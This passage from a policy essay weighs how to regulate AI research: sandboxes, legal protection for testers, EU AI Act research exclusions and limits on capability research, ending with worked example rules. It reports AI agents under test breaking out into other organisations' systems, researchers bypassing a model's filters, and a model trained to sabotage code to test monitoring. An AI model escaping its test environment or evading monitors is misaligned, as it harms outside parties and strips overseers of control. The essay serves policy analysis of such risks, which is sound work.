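| Regulatory sandbox | New methods that existing rules fit badly | Stay in the sandbox to avoid the ordinary rules |
| Legal protection for good-faith testers | Outsiders looking for flaws | Attack a system, then claim to have been testing it |
| Public compute | Researchers without a rich employer | Use subsidised chips for commercial work |

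Officials cannot observe motives, so it is hard to exempt research by its purpose, even if that seems the fairest approach. The same experiment may produce a scientific paper and a better product. An institution's status is easier to check but is a poor guide to safety. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to white supremacists, used a false letterhead to pose as a laboratory and bought plague bacteria by mail. The anthrax in the 2001 letters presumably came from a real federal laboratory. Both cases, which Morse recounts, suggest that regulators should judge a project by the harm it could do if it went wrong, regardless of who runs it.

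Notification is the best default for research because it takes little time and still keeps officials informed. It cannot prevent harm that occurs before an official reads the notice, so dangerous experiments need a safety standard that applies from the first day.

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try something new under official supervision, for a limited time and with some rules relaxed. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, participants who follow the agreed plan and official guidance in good faith face no administrative fines under the Act, though they remain liable for damage to others. This arrangement suits a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool, but it suits a frontier laboratory less well because its staff start new experiments too often for supervisors to agree a plan for each.

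Legal protection for testers would stop a provider from suing them or closing their accounts for trying to defeat its safeguards. To keep attackers from using this protection as an excuse, the law could require testers to register beforehand, stay out of other people's systems, and report flaws privately before publishing them. The protection should also cover findings that reflect badly on the provider. Amazon's researchers worked for a powerful company when they bypassed Fable 5's filters, but a graduate student who did the same might worry about losing access.

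Public compute, or chips that a government lends to researchers, directly addresses the cost of research, but it also lets officials decide which questions people can afford to study. The stem-cell policy reduced American research without banning any of it, and a government that disliked certain AI research could do the same by refusing to lend chips for it.

### The two exclusions in the EU's AI Act

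The AI Act exempts research by purpose and by stage. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service.

Pistillo reads the first exclusion narrowly. A model that scientists use does not qualify if a company also sells it, because it then has more than one purpose. The Act's preamble distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which Article 2(8) protects only temporarily, but the Act defines neither term. Pistillo therefore looks to EU chemicals law, which relaxes some duties for scientific research that uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. By analogy, AI research would be scientific if it were small-scale, contained and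 not aimed at a product. Training a model to deceive in order to study deception would probably qualify, while finding ways to use chips more efficiently probably would not.

Pistillo admits that both the size test and the purpose test have weaknesses. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but has no product, while a study of how models learn might supply the design of a company's next model. EU privacy law defines scientific research much more broadly, including technological development and privately funded research.

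*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns academics that the Act may apply to them and that its exceptions often fit AI research badly. Publication is one likely difficulty. If a university group posts its model's weights so that others can check its results, people can also use the model for any purpose. Pistillo cites an argument by the legal scholars Hacker, Engel and Mauer that such a release probably ends the scientific exclusion. The group could therefore take on duties that it would have avoided by keeping the weights private.

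The second exclusion also has an unclear boundary. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* warns that such testing often cannot be clearly separated from laboratory development.

### Whether the exclusions cover the 2026 break-ins

This boundary became a practical question when AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

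Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the legal dispute, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both positions. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and called it a stretch to treat an escaped agent as a system put into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

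Scannell's reading fits the text better. Putting a system into service means using it for the first time for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. The exclusion does not cover real-world testing, but this helps the Commission little, because the attack was an accident and the Act describes such testing as a temporary trial with human participants and official approval. The Commission has a stronger argument from the exclusion's purpose. The exclusion lets developers experiment before they expose outsiders to a model, and these tests did expose outsiders. Simon Blanchette, a lecturer quoted in McGill University's *OpenAI safety test exposes gaps in AI governance* (2026), objects that safety tests can shift risk onto people who never agreed to take part. The Commission would also have a better case over any model that was already on the EU market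 when it escaped, since Article 2(8) protects only work done before a model reaches the market.

Even if the Commission wins, its interpretation would make a poor checkpoint. A company would not learn that the Act applied until its model had escaped, and officials could not order it to isolate a test before something went wrong. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers and could open formal investigations that month.

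Lawmakers could settle the matter by narrowing Article 2(8) so that it exempts a risky test only if the developer isolates it from outside systems. The burden on laboratories would depend on how many experiments required a filing. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments a year, and 40 of them give a model hacking tools or a possible route to the internet. If each filing takes ten hours, filing for every experiment would take 10,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of about six people. Filing for only the 40 would take 400 hours. If each of these experiments also had to wait 14 days for approval, the laboratory would lose 14,000 project-days in the first case and 560 in the second.

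A badly designed change could also discourage testing. A company that faces a large fine whenever a hacking test goes wrong may run fewer such tests, and both the company and the regulator would then know less about what its models can do. Lower penalties for companies that met the isolation standard and promptly reported the accident would reduce this effect.

### Whether to limit capability research

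These protections all assume that society wants the research to continue. Barnett argues that governments trying to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to limit some research, because better training methods would gradually weaken any cap on training compute. Barnett would ideally restrict only research that increases general capabilities or undermines the cap, but leaves the exact scope open. Governments could track the researchers able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett thinks there are so few that a secret programme could struggle to recruit them unnoticed.

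Regular interviews about unpublished ideas would seriously intrude on scientific freedom. Officials would also struggle to decide which ideas to restrict. A cheaper training method that lets a company build a stronger model also lets a university afford an experiment. A safety researcher who works out how a model reasons may show others how to improve it. If the boundary between permitted and restricted work were vague, researchers would probably avoid permitted work close to it, just as select-agent researchers feared accidental violations.

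Barnett concedes that enforcement could fail. Researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states might hide classified programmes. If AI systems could do the research themselves, watching people would achieve much less. The stem-cell study gives some support to the first worry, since American scientists kept working, partly through partners in more permissive countries. Barnett proposes an international agreement with inspections, which no single regulator can provide.

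Imperfect limits on research could still gain time. If they slowed the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability from threefold to 1.5-fold, that compute would take 5.7 years to fall by nine-tenths instead of 2.1, and a cap on compute would stay effective for longer. Governments would have to weigh the extra three and a half years against the discoveries lost. Such limits make sense only for a government that already believes further progress is intolerably dangerous. A government that only wants companies to test models before release can leave research methods unrestricted.

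### Sorting four projects

Suppose a regulator adopts the following rules, which apply to universities and companies alike:

1. A project that uses less than 10^23 FLOP has no duties, unless it involves a frontier model, weapons or hacking.
2. Anyone who trains a frontier model to misbehave, or gives any model hacking tools, must notify the regulator and isolate the experiment, but may start at once.
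3. Registered testers may attack the safeguards of a released model without losing access or facing a lawsuit from its provider. They must stay out of other people's systems and report flaws privately first.
4. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must notify the regulator beforehand. It also needs approval, which officials must decide on within 30 days, before the model may change production code or start training runs.

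| Invented project | Rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A student trains a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens to study how it learns arithmetic | 1 | The student starts immediately and files nothing |
| A company's safety team trains a copy of its frontier model to sabotage code, to see whether monitoring software notices | 2 | The team notifies the regulator, isolates the copy and starts the same day |
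| A charity tries to make a public chatbot write working attack software | 3 | The charity registers once, tests freely and reports what it finds |
| A company uses 2×10^26 FLOP to train a model that only its own researchers will use | 4 | Training starts after notification, but the model waits up to 30 days for the two permissions |

The student's project takes 6 × 10^9 × 2×10^10 = 1.2×10^20 FLOP, almost a thousand times less than the limit. The safety team and the company training its own research model could both call their work scientific, so an exemption based on purpose might cover both. These rules treat them differently because the safety team's model stays in isolation, while the company's model could help build its successor. The charity would lose its protection if it tried the attack software on a real hospital.

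The student's case becomes harder if the student discovers a training method that needs only a tenth as much compute. Under these rules, the student can publish it the same day. Another company could then train a model as capable as the one in the last row with 2×10^25 FLOP, well below the level at which it would have to notify anyone. Barnett would want governments to be able to restrict such a finding, but they would never learn of it through a threshold based on experiment size.
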